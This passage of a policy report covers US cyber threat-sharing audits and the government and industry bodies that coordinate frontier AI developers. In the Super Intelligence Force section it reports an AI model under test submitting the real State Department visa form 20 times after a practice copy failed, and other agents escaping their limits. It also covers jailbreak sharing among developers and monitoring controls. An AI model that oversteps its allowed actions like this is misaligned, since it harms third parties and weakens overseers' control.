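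The model's most important omission is that withholding is hard to detect. A firm that hides a break-in looks just like a firm that had none. Let *p* be the chance that the others find out. A silent firm now saves 3 for certain and risks, with probability *p*, losing 5 in every later round. Sharing pays if:

*p* × 5*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 3

If the others discover one hidden incident in ten, *d* has to be at least 0.86, which is much harder to meet. If legal protection cut the cost of sharing from 3 to 1, the threshold would drop to 0.59 at the same discovery rate.

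Real firms also differ in what they can offer. A large bank with its own intelligence team has plenty to report but would learn little from a small bank. Members may not carry out the threat to exclude a firm, because they would lose its reports and may depend on its services. Even in the repeated game, no firm sharing is a stable outcome, because a firm gains nothing by starting to share if no others do.

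### What the audits counted

AIS has left the best numerical record of sharing. The DHS Office of Inspector General published these totals from CISA's data:

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
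| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) audited the information-sharing system for 2019 and 2020 and found more participants and more indicators but limited progress on the quality of the information. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes the finding that the information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". The auditors attributed this partly to a staff shortage at CISA and partly to the small number of participants that contributed indicators. Many participants evidently took information without giving any, as one would expect from the example of the five firms when nobody enforces exclusion.

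The inspector general's 2024 audit found that participation had fallen by more than half from 2020 to 2022 and the number of indicators by 93%, The Record reported. Most of the drop in indicators came from one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million of them and stopped because of unspecified security concerns. CISA also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors, which is the focus of FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*.

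The recovery in 2024 again depended on one participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined that March and passes on indicators from its customers. It added more than 4 million indicators to each of two collections within AIS, one for federal agencies and one for all participants. Without it, the year's total would have been at most about 2.3 million. The platform may well have sent the same indicators to both collections, in which case the total counts them twice.

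CISA put the cost of AIS at about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants. The per-participant figure is crude because an ISAC counts as one participant but may serve thousands of organisations. The inspector general also asked 135 participants how well the service worked, and only ten replied, all private companies. Those the auditors interviewed called AIS useful, but with a response rate of 7%, the views of the rest are unknown.

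The inspectors general of seven departments and agencies reached a more favourable conclusion in their joint report on 2023 and 2024. They found that sharing had improved, that agencies generally shared indicators on time and with the right recipients, and that there was no known harm to privacy. However, they mainly checked whether agencies had followed the 2015 act, and an agency can comply fully while companies leave the service. Their privacy finding is still useful because critics of such laws often fear that companies will hand over personal data along with the technical indicators.

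For its 2023 review, which looked beyond AIS, GAO interviewed officials from the 14 agencies and representatives of seven outside bodies, including four SCCs and two ISACs. Of these 21 organisations, 13 cited limited money and staff, and 13 cited limits on sharing classified or sensitive information. Ten said information arrived late, nine said companies were reluctant to share voluntarily, nine said recipients could not act on what they got, and eight said relationships were weak. One outside body said the FBI had briefed it on a threat about five months after its discovery.

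GAO asked open questions and counted the organisations that raised each problem, so its figures show how common each complaint was but not how much damage the problem did. It also chose the outside organisations for their role in information sharing, which left out companies that had never taken part.

### Has the sharing prevented harm?

These audits counted indicators, participants, clearances and complaints, but none measured whether shared information stopped an attack. The number of indicators shared doesn't show how useful they were, since they could prevent a disaster or only describe attacks that every firewall already blocks.

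In 2023, GAO recommended that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cyber policy from the White House, choose outcome measures for its information-sharing plans. The office agreed that the plans lacked such measures but rejected the recommendation. In December 2024, its officials described work to add them to a later plan, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

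GAO also asked CISA to assess whether the government was using the right mix of information-sharing methods and whether it should retire some. In September 2025, CISA sent GAO agendas and notes from its monthly classified briefings for infrastructure companies. GAO replied that CISA had not compared the briefings with the older methods or shown how the briefings affected them.

CISA could get better, though imperfect, evidence by comparing how quickly ISAC members and non-members repair the same flaw, or by asking utilities how often they blocked an intruder because of a warning they had not received elsewhere. Members probably have better security staff to begin with, which would make the ISAC look more effective than it is. A fairer test would be to send some warnings to randomly chosen members a day earlier than to others, though few officials would want to delay a warning about a serious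 threat.

The 2015 act recently lapsed twice while the councils were without their legal framework, which offers another way to study how well the system works. If either the act or the framework prevented much harm, its absence should have had a detectable effect, but no published study appears to have looked for one. The silence FDD reported from the oil and gas sector shows that some information stopped flowing, but not that anyone suffered an attack as a result.

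Even with good data, a researcher would struggle to separate the causes, because the states' ISAC lost its federal funding and CISA issued fewer alerts in the same period. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, blames the drop in alerts on cuts to federal staff and budgets.

Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in information sharing without a long-term extension of the act. His statement carries some weight because he wants Congress to renew the act and so has little reason to play down the damage. But 35 business associations told Congress in November 2026 that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the act provides. MeriTalk's account of their letter includes no measurements to support this.

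Both views may be right, for different companies. Firms that have exchanged information for years have contracts, trusted contacts and lawyers who know the risks, so they can keep sharing through a short lapse. Daniel thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged other organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. A count of reports from existing members would not show that loss.

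## Which government bodies already bring frontier AI developers together?

Frontier AI developers have no sector council, but since 2024 the US government has created or planned seven other arrangements for dealing with them. Presidents and their departments set these up without new legislation, so a later administration can also end them without legislation. The earliest, an advisory board at DHS, lasted nine months.

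### The DHS AI Safety and Security Board, 2024–2025

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI instructed the Secretary of Homeland Security to create the board under section 871, the same power DHS had used for CIPAC. The board was to advise the department and infrastructure operators on using AI securely and responding to incidents involving AI. Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary, chose the members and announced 22 of them in April 2024.

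| Type of member | Seats | Who they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | 3 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet (the parent of Google DeepMind) |
| Other companies | 10 | Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, AMD, IBM, Cisco, Adobe, Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum, Northrop Grumman |
| Public officials | 3 | The governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle, the White House science adviser |
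| Civil society | 4 | Center for Democracy and Technology, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Humane Intelligence |
| Academics and think tank researchers | 2 | Stanford University, Brookings Institution |

Microsoft, Amazon and IBM also trained AI models, and counting them would raise the number of developers to six. Companies held 13 of the 22 seats. Mayorkas said he had deliberately left out social media companies, which excluded Meta even though it was a major AI developer. No water utility, power company or hospital had a seat.

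In November 2024, DHS published the board's main product, a framework of roles and responsibilities for AI in critical infrastructure. It assigned voluntary tasks to cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Developers, for example, were to test their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessment of the riskier ones. Operators were to be open about where they used AI.

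President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees that same month. The framework had been public for about two months by then, too short a time to show whether any company changed its behaviour. The board gave advice but did not run a regular exchange of threat information, so it did only part of what a sector council does.

### The planned AI-ISAC

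The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC) to spread "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across the critical infrastructure sectors. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job to DHS, the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that evaluates AI models with their developers' agreement.

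An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI would be the first to serve a technology rather than a sector. A developer that caught criminals using its model to write malware could warn banks and hospitals through the center, and agencies could send their own warnings back.

In February 2026, seven months after the plan appeared, the administration still had not settled the centre's design. Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, called it the subject of "a pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He gave no launch date, and officials were still weighing several options. He wanted to balance government and industry leadership, and to avoid duplicating private groups' work or leaving companies so dissatisfied that they later formed a parallel group.

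A private organisation launched in October 2025 also uses the name AI-ISAC, but it is not the body in the Action Plan.

IT-ISAC, the ISAC for the information technology industry, doubts that the government needs a new centre. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* points out that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has proposed a separate ISAC for phishing. IT-ISAC's members already discuss AI threats in dedicated forums. ISACs for other sectors know how a threat affects their own members' equipment, and a national council links them. The government can already send intelligence about AI-driven attacks through these channels.

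IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre could compete with it for members and attention. Its argument is still persuasive for attacks that use AI. A hospital needs the same warning about a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote the email. The argument is weaker for attacks on AI systems, such as model theft, because only a few companies have relevant experience and they may not want to discuss it in a forum with hundreds of others. The argument also doesn't cover models that misbehave without an attacker.

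### Gold Eagle, the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse

By spring 2026, AI models could find software flaws that human experts had missed for years, and the administration turned to that problem before it had settled its plans for the AI-ISAC. On 2 June, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. AI companies and infrastructure operators would take part voluntarily.

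The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle (Mondaq, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). This was twelve days after the 2 July deadline, although the agencies may have formed the group earlier. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run Gold Eagle.

The order directs the clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws so that participants don't interfere with one another, confirm that reported flaws are real, and set priorities for repairing them and distributing the repairs. Suppose three developers' models find the same flaw in a program that thousands of companies use, along with hundreds of suspected flaws that turn out to be harmless. Without screening, the program's maintainers, who may be a few volunteers, would have to read every report. Gold Eagle is meant to discard the false alarms and merge the duplicates before the maintainers see them.

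Confirmed flaws then go to the software's maker through VINCE, a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used for this. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* adds that Gold Eagle is supposed to deliver confirmed information faster to agencies and infrastructure operators. A flaw in a water utility's software would have followed most of this route before Gold Eagle. The initial sorting is new, and it matters more as models produce more reports.

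Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) described a group that would formally bring together AI developers and providers of essential services. No list of participating companies appears to be public, though the Treasury's statements suggested an early emphasis on banks. Without names or numbers, outsiders can't tell whether small utilities receive the results or whether most developers contribute.

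Gold Eagle adds no new legal protection. Companies that share details of flaws through it rely largely on the 2015 information-sharing act, so another lapse in that act would affect them too. Gold Eagle would need the FACA exemption only if the Treasury started asking participants for joint advice.

### The classified test and 30 days of early access

Section 3 of the June order deals with models that their developers have not yet released. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to design a procedure with three steps:

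1. The government runs a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials, whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of infrastructure.

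In the order's second step, the 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, which may come much earlier than its public release. For example, a developer that planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 March could grant the government access from 30 January, and the public might not get the model until the summer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected partners before any wider release. News reports usually describe the second step as 30 days before a model's release, which suggests release to the public.

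The administration finished the framework in early August, on or shortly after the deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* gives no details of the framework but reports that the White House planned to meet with industry to discuss it. Officials had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not intend to publish it, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. The same article cites a report that the reviews would cover only the most powerful models from US developers. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

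Twenty-eight organisations, including the free-market group Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked Trump to release the White House AI framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which they signed, accepts that some parts may have to stay confidential but asks to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works. It argues that a framework known only to the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers, who cannot prepare for a review whose terms they have not seen.

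Semafor's columnist is less concerned about the secrecy. He thinks the government can't yet reliably certify a model as safe, and that the framework is mainly useful for giving officials early notice of what is coming. Knowledge of new hacking abilities is useful for attack as well as defence, so a government would want to keep it private. That is a good reason to classify the test questions and results, but the coalition has the stronger case for publishing the rules on who qualifies for a review, how long it takes and how the government protects a developer's secrets.

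The order also rules out any mandatory licence or advance approval for new models. In practice, though, a company that hopes to sell to the government, or fears displeasing it, may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing" the administration's current approach.

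The framework has two limits as a substitute for a council. Each developer deals with the government separately, so the order gives developers no forum for comparing what the reviews found. The test also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI's remit is wider than the June order's test, and it began examining unreleased models earlier. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025 and kept it in the Commerce Department. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*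 lists the developers' partnership with CAISI among the existing "building blocks" of a national safety system.

These agreements are voluntary and separate. A company can show its tests to government scientists without revealing them to a competitor, which makes it easier to be frank. FACA does not impede these one-to-one dealings. But if CAISI's staff found the same weakness in two companies' models, they would need both companies' cooperation to warn a third, and infrastructure operators would not be included in the discussions.

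The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published by Broadband Breakfast, that CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. The government hired one director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. It has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump wants the government to call AI "super intelligence".

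Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both are possible, and since CAISI no longer publishes, outsiders would struggle to tell whether its conclusions had changed.

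The June order did not name CAISI. Section 3 gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through CAISI's parent institute, while the NSA decides which models are covered. A developer may deal with CAISI under its agreement and with the NSA under the framework, and it is not public how the two arrangements fit together. Some members of Congress want to settle this in CAISI's favour. A House discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, according to Hashim and colleagues. Most of its provisions would not take effect until 18 months after passage.

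### The White House Accord

The June order and CAISI's agreements rely on the government to examine models, while the White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves that work to the companies. Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the 2024 board, are not among the signatories.

The Accord creates no legal duties, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. Each company commits itself to four layers of control:

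- **Monitoring.** The company watches its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they do not break into computer systems.
- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It assesses the same controls independently.
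- **A committee of independent directors.** It receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and oversees the repairs.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces long passages of the accord. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments includes a report to the government or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies choose their own auditors and that there is no shared method of testing. Two companies could therefore both pass audits that examined quite different things.

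A fifth commitment comes closest to creating a council. The companies will meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". That would give them a continuing forum on AI safety, which sector councils have never provided. The Accord does not settle what competitors may lawfully agree on in such a forum. It says that turning the steps into law later "may make sense".

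The signatories met administration officials on 3 December to discuss carrying out the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates they agreed:

| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter |
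| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

The dates make the Accord easier to check than it was in September, because a company either has an auditor on 31 December or doesn't. But four weeks is a short time to find an outside firm that can judge whether a frontier model is under control, so the quality of the audit may suffer if a company settles for whichever firm is available.

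At the meeting, officials also repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Hashim and colleagues report that in the same week the NSA urged immediate action to upgrade encryption standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. The two messages are compatible, since replacing encryption takes years and has to start early, but a bank's security chief could easily have read them as contradictory. A sector council exists partly to explain such messages to the operators who must act on them, and the White House's list of attendees includes no operators.

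### The Super Intelligence Force

The officials at that meeting came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice chairs: Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. The members also include the vice president and the defence secretary. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are outside participants.

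AI companies have no seats on the Force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it is to consult them, along with infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. The Force resembles a Government Coordinating Council without a corresponding industry council. The closest equivalent to an industry council is the group of six companies that signed the Accord. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord.

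According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its recommendations. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The Force also commissioned the President's science advisers to study AI risks. The study will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability", the last of which includes safety from AI, a subject the June order barely touches. Separate committees handle incident reporting, infrastructure protection, and law enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

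Incident reporting became the Force's first priority because an Anthropic model under test submitted visa forms to the US State Department. The model was supposed to complete a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on the department's website and submitted that instead. It did this 20 times between May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, but the public learned of it only in October.

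CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI and other companies revealed further cases of AI agents escaping their limits, often weeks or months afterwards and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. These cases are some of the best evidence that purely voluntary disclosure leaves gaps, though they don't show how large the gaps are, since nobody can count the incidents that remain secret.

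The Force told developers in October that they must disclose incidents immediately, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate delay. Michael is designing a system for companies to tell the government about breaches, hacks and successful attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. On 16 October three agencies, including CISA, published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. The first meeting had not covered new laws or rules, so the demand for immediate disclosure seems to have rested on political pressure rather than a specific legal duty. The Force's reported charter includes considering whether to create such a duty.

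At a meeting on 12 November, Michael reported progress on national standards for such reports, and the Force discussed how to let companies that operate critical infrastructure disclose attacks "without fear of legal consequences". The administration's account of the meeting includes no comparable offer to AI developers, and Clayton's public remarks suggest one is unlikely. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he tells companies whose products break into websites that "you are responsible", but also asks them for a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue.

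A developer may find it hard to respond to both requests. The Justice Department has its own task force, which organises criminal and civil enforcement on AI and is the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The head of the Federal Trade Commission, which also brings cases against companies, is a vice chair of the Force. A company that reports a fault in its model to the Force therefore cannot assume that the report will be kept from people who might penalise the company. The designers of the 1998 information centre tried to avoid this problem by keeping it out of regulation and law enforcement.

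That drawback may be worth accepting. When a model enters someone else's computer, the victim has an interest in accountability as well as future prevention, and a confidential body with no enforcement role would do little for them. But companies have less reason to volunteer reports to a body with an enforcement role, so the law would need to require reporting and penalize silence. The Force currently carries the threat of enforcement, but reporting to it is voluntary, as far as anyone has shown.

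FACA may become a problem if the meetings with the Accord's signatories continue. The act exempts groups made up entirely of federal employees, but it could apply if officials repeatedly ask the same six companies for joint advice. It could also apply to the Force itself, depending on the legal status of its two outside participants. Only the Secretary of Homeland Security, who does not chair the Force, could use Section 871 to exempt a group from the act. The 3 December meeting dealt with how companies would carry out promises they had already made, which probably carries less legal risk than advice on policy.

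It is undecided whether the Force will continue beyond February. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Michael wants to show that the government is already handling the matter. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that on 4 November he promised to publish, within a week or two, the laws that apply to AI developers, and warned that otherwise "535 legislators" might write a law that killed the industry. Trahan's bill, Senator Adam Schiff's bill and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

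### How the seven compare with a standing council

None of the seven arrangements gives frontier AI all the features of a sector council.

| Body | Fixed company membership | Regular joint meetings | Exchange of information | Joint advice to government | Main subject | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety and Security Board | Yes, chosen by the Secretary | Yes, while it lasted | No regular threat exchange | Yes | AI in infrastructure | Ended in January 2025 |
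| AI-ISAC | Not settled | Not settled | Planned, on threats | Not its purpose | Security of AI and attacks using AI | Undecided in February 2026 |
| Gold Eagle | Voluntary, no public list | Not known | Yes, on software flaws | Not its purpose | Flaws that AI finds | Launched in July 2026 |
| Early-access framework | No, each developer joins separately | No | Access to models and test results | No | Models' cyber capabilities | Final since August, text unpublished in September |
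| CAISI agreements | No, each developer signs separately | No | Access to models and research findings | No | Evaluation of models' risks | No permanent director in November 2026 |
| White House Accord | Yes, six signatories | Promised | Safety practices, among companies | Not provided for | Safety from AI | First deadline on 31 December 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force | No, officials and two outsiders | Yes, without company members | Incident reports, under design | No, it consults companies | Both security and safety | Recommendations due in February 2027 |

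## What have AI developers set up among themselves, and does antitrust law allow it?

Six large AI developers already exchange safety information through a non-profit that they fund and govern. Three of them also plan to create a second body, which would set standards for testing models and might also test models itself. Both bodies require rivals to cooperate, which US antitrust law allows for some purposes but not others.

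### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Their joint announcement, published in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, listed its tasks as supporting safety research, identifying good practice and building secure channels between companies and governments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum required both to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of including safeguards.

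Chris Meserole, a technology policy researcher who runs the Forum, told a House subcommittee in June that it still had six members (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Nvidia and xAI, which signed the White House Accord, are not among them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists the conditions for joining. An applicant must prove that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. Its internal reviews must be able to delay or stop a release, but the Forum sets no common rule about when they should. The applicant must also support outside evaluations and help pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

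The Frontier Model Forum's founders originally defined a frontier model as one that exceeded the most advanced models in existence. Read literally, that covered only the current leader's model. The definition in the Forum's *Our mission* is now wider and includes any model that outperforms every model widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer with such a model can join even if rivals have released better ones in the past year.

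Member companies fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on its operating board. The founders promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the operating board. The Forum does not lobby, whereas a Sector Coordinating Council exists partly to advise the government on policy.

### What the members share with one another

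All the members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers to define its scope. It covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security. One example is a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards.
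- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share what they know about the attackers and their methods.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

If a tester at one company finds a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model, the competitor may use it to strengthen its safeguards, design a safety test or generate examples that train its model to refuse. The agreement limits recipients to nine uses of this kind, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The competitor's sales staff cannot use the jailbreak to win customers.

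Members have shared information under the agreement, but outsiders know little about how much. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update, reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They also used shared material to write guidance and build test datasets for requests that could serve either research or an attack. In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms.

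The Frontier Model Forum has published three documents on the programme, dated March 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 in its *FMF Information Sharing*. None gives the number of reports, a response time or an example of one company fixing a flaw because another had warned it. The members have good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but they could publish totals without helping an attacker. Until they do, the only evidence that the exchange works comes from the Forum, which runs it.

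In May 2026 the agreement still did not include government agencies or other AI companies. The Forum planned a trial with other frontier developers first and was exploring what it might share with governments. Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than building new institutions. He has an interest in that advice because he runs one of those channels. Three Forum members still started work on a new institution within months.

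### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for the United States to create an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he wrote that the money would "likely mostly come from industry" because the work would need top technical staff and a lot of computing power. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he wanted US government backing. The organisation could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms.

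OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of an AI safety group. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that they had first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

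The Authority's name is provisional, and most public information about it comes from unnamed people. The companies reportedly approached two possible chief executives: Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Accounts of the Authority's work differ in emphasis. In one, it would turn the three companies' public promises about safety into practical benchmarks, help developers test models before release, and perhaps run its own tests. In another, it would set standards for testing and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Neither account explains how it would punish a company that broke the rules.

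None of the three companies appears to have announced a launch by early December 2026. OpenAI's statement described a project under way, so the Authority is best treated as a plan. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August but remains chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). On 4 December he endorsed a set of voluntary AI principles at Buckingham Palace and said they addressed questions that "cannot be left to technologists alone". An authority run only by three AI companies would fit poorly with that view.

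The comparison with FINRA is also weaker without a government role. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A developer could refuse to join the Standards Authority, or leave after an unwelcome decision. A company that the Authority treated unfairly could sue under antitrust law but would have no regulator to appeal to.

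### Where antitrust law draws the line

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts read the section as a ban on unreasonable restraints. They condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, including price fixing between competitors. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which has three steps:

1. The challenger shows that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or keeping products off the market.
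2. The companies show that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible.
3. The challenger can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

The Justice Department can bring criminal or civil antitrust cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones. State attorneys general can also sue. Private companies and customers can sue and recover three times their losses.

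Sharing facts is different from agreeing to delay a release. For example, two developers might both plan to release a model in March. The first discovers that a certain kind of question gets its model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and it warns the second. The second tests its own model, finds the same weakness and postpones its release until June. It makes that decision alone, and a third company with a safe model can still sell in March.

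Now suppose the first two developers agree to wait until June. Neither has to fear losing customers to the other in the meantime, and the customers lose three months of choice. An agreement between rivals to hold back their products is a limit on output, which courts usually treat much like price fixing. Judges might apply the rule of reason here because the circumstances are new, but the companies would still have to show a benefit to competition at the second step of that test.

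Public safety alone may not count as such a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence, holding that the rule of reason concerns effects on competition and that Congress had already decided competition serves the public. Developers could argue that a serious accident would destroy demand for everyone's models. That is closer to an argument about competition, though no court appears to have accepted it for AI.

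Cooperation can also delay safety improvements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big US carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that would reduce air pollution. Their cooperation had begun as joint research into smog, and they settled without admitting the charge. AI developers could likewise agree on a weak safety measure so that none of them had to spend money on a better one.

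| What rivals do | Effect on competition | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Share a jailbreak or an attacker's methods | Little or none | Usually lawful |
| Share prices or planned release dates | Each can adjust its plans to the others' | Risky, depends on the effects |
| Adopt a common safety test | The test may favour the companies that wrote it | Usually lawful if voluntary and fair |
| Agree to deny computing power to developers that fail the test | Shuts out competitors | High risk |
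| Agree to slow training or delay release | Fewer and later products | Highest risk |

The Forum's agreement mostly belongs in the table's first row. Its capabilities category is riskier, because a company that warns its rivals about an unreleased model's hacking ability also tells them how good its next product is. The limits on use reduce that risk, as long as the safety staff who receive the warning keep it from colleagues who plan products.

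The Standards Authority would mainly do the work in the third row, and whether that was lawful would depend on the details. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipes that carry electrical wiring, had packed a standards meeting with people they recruited to vote against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled that they were not immune from an antitrust suit. The risk is greater for AI because Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out the computing power that smaller developers need. If those three agreed to serve only certified developers, smaller developers might have to meet a voluntary standard to stay in business.

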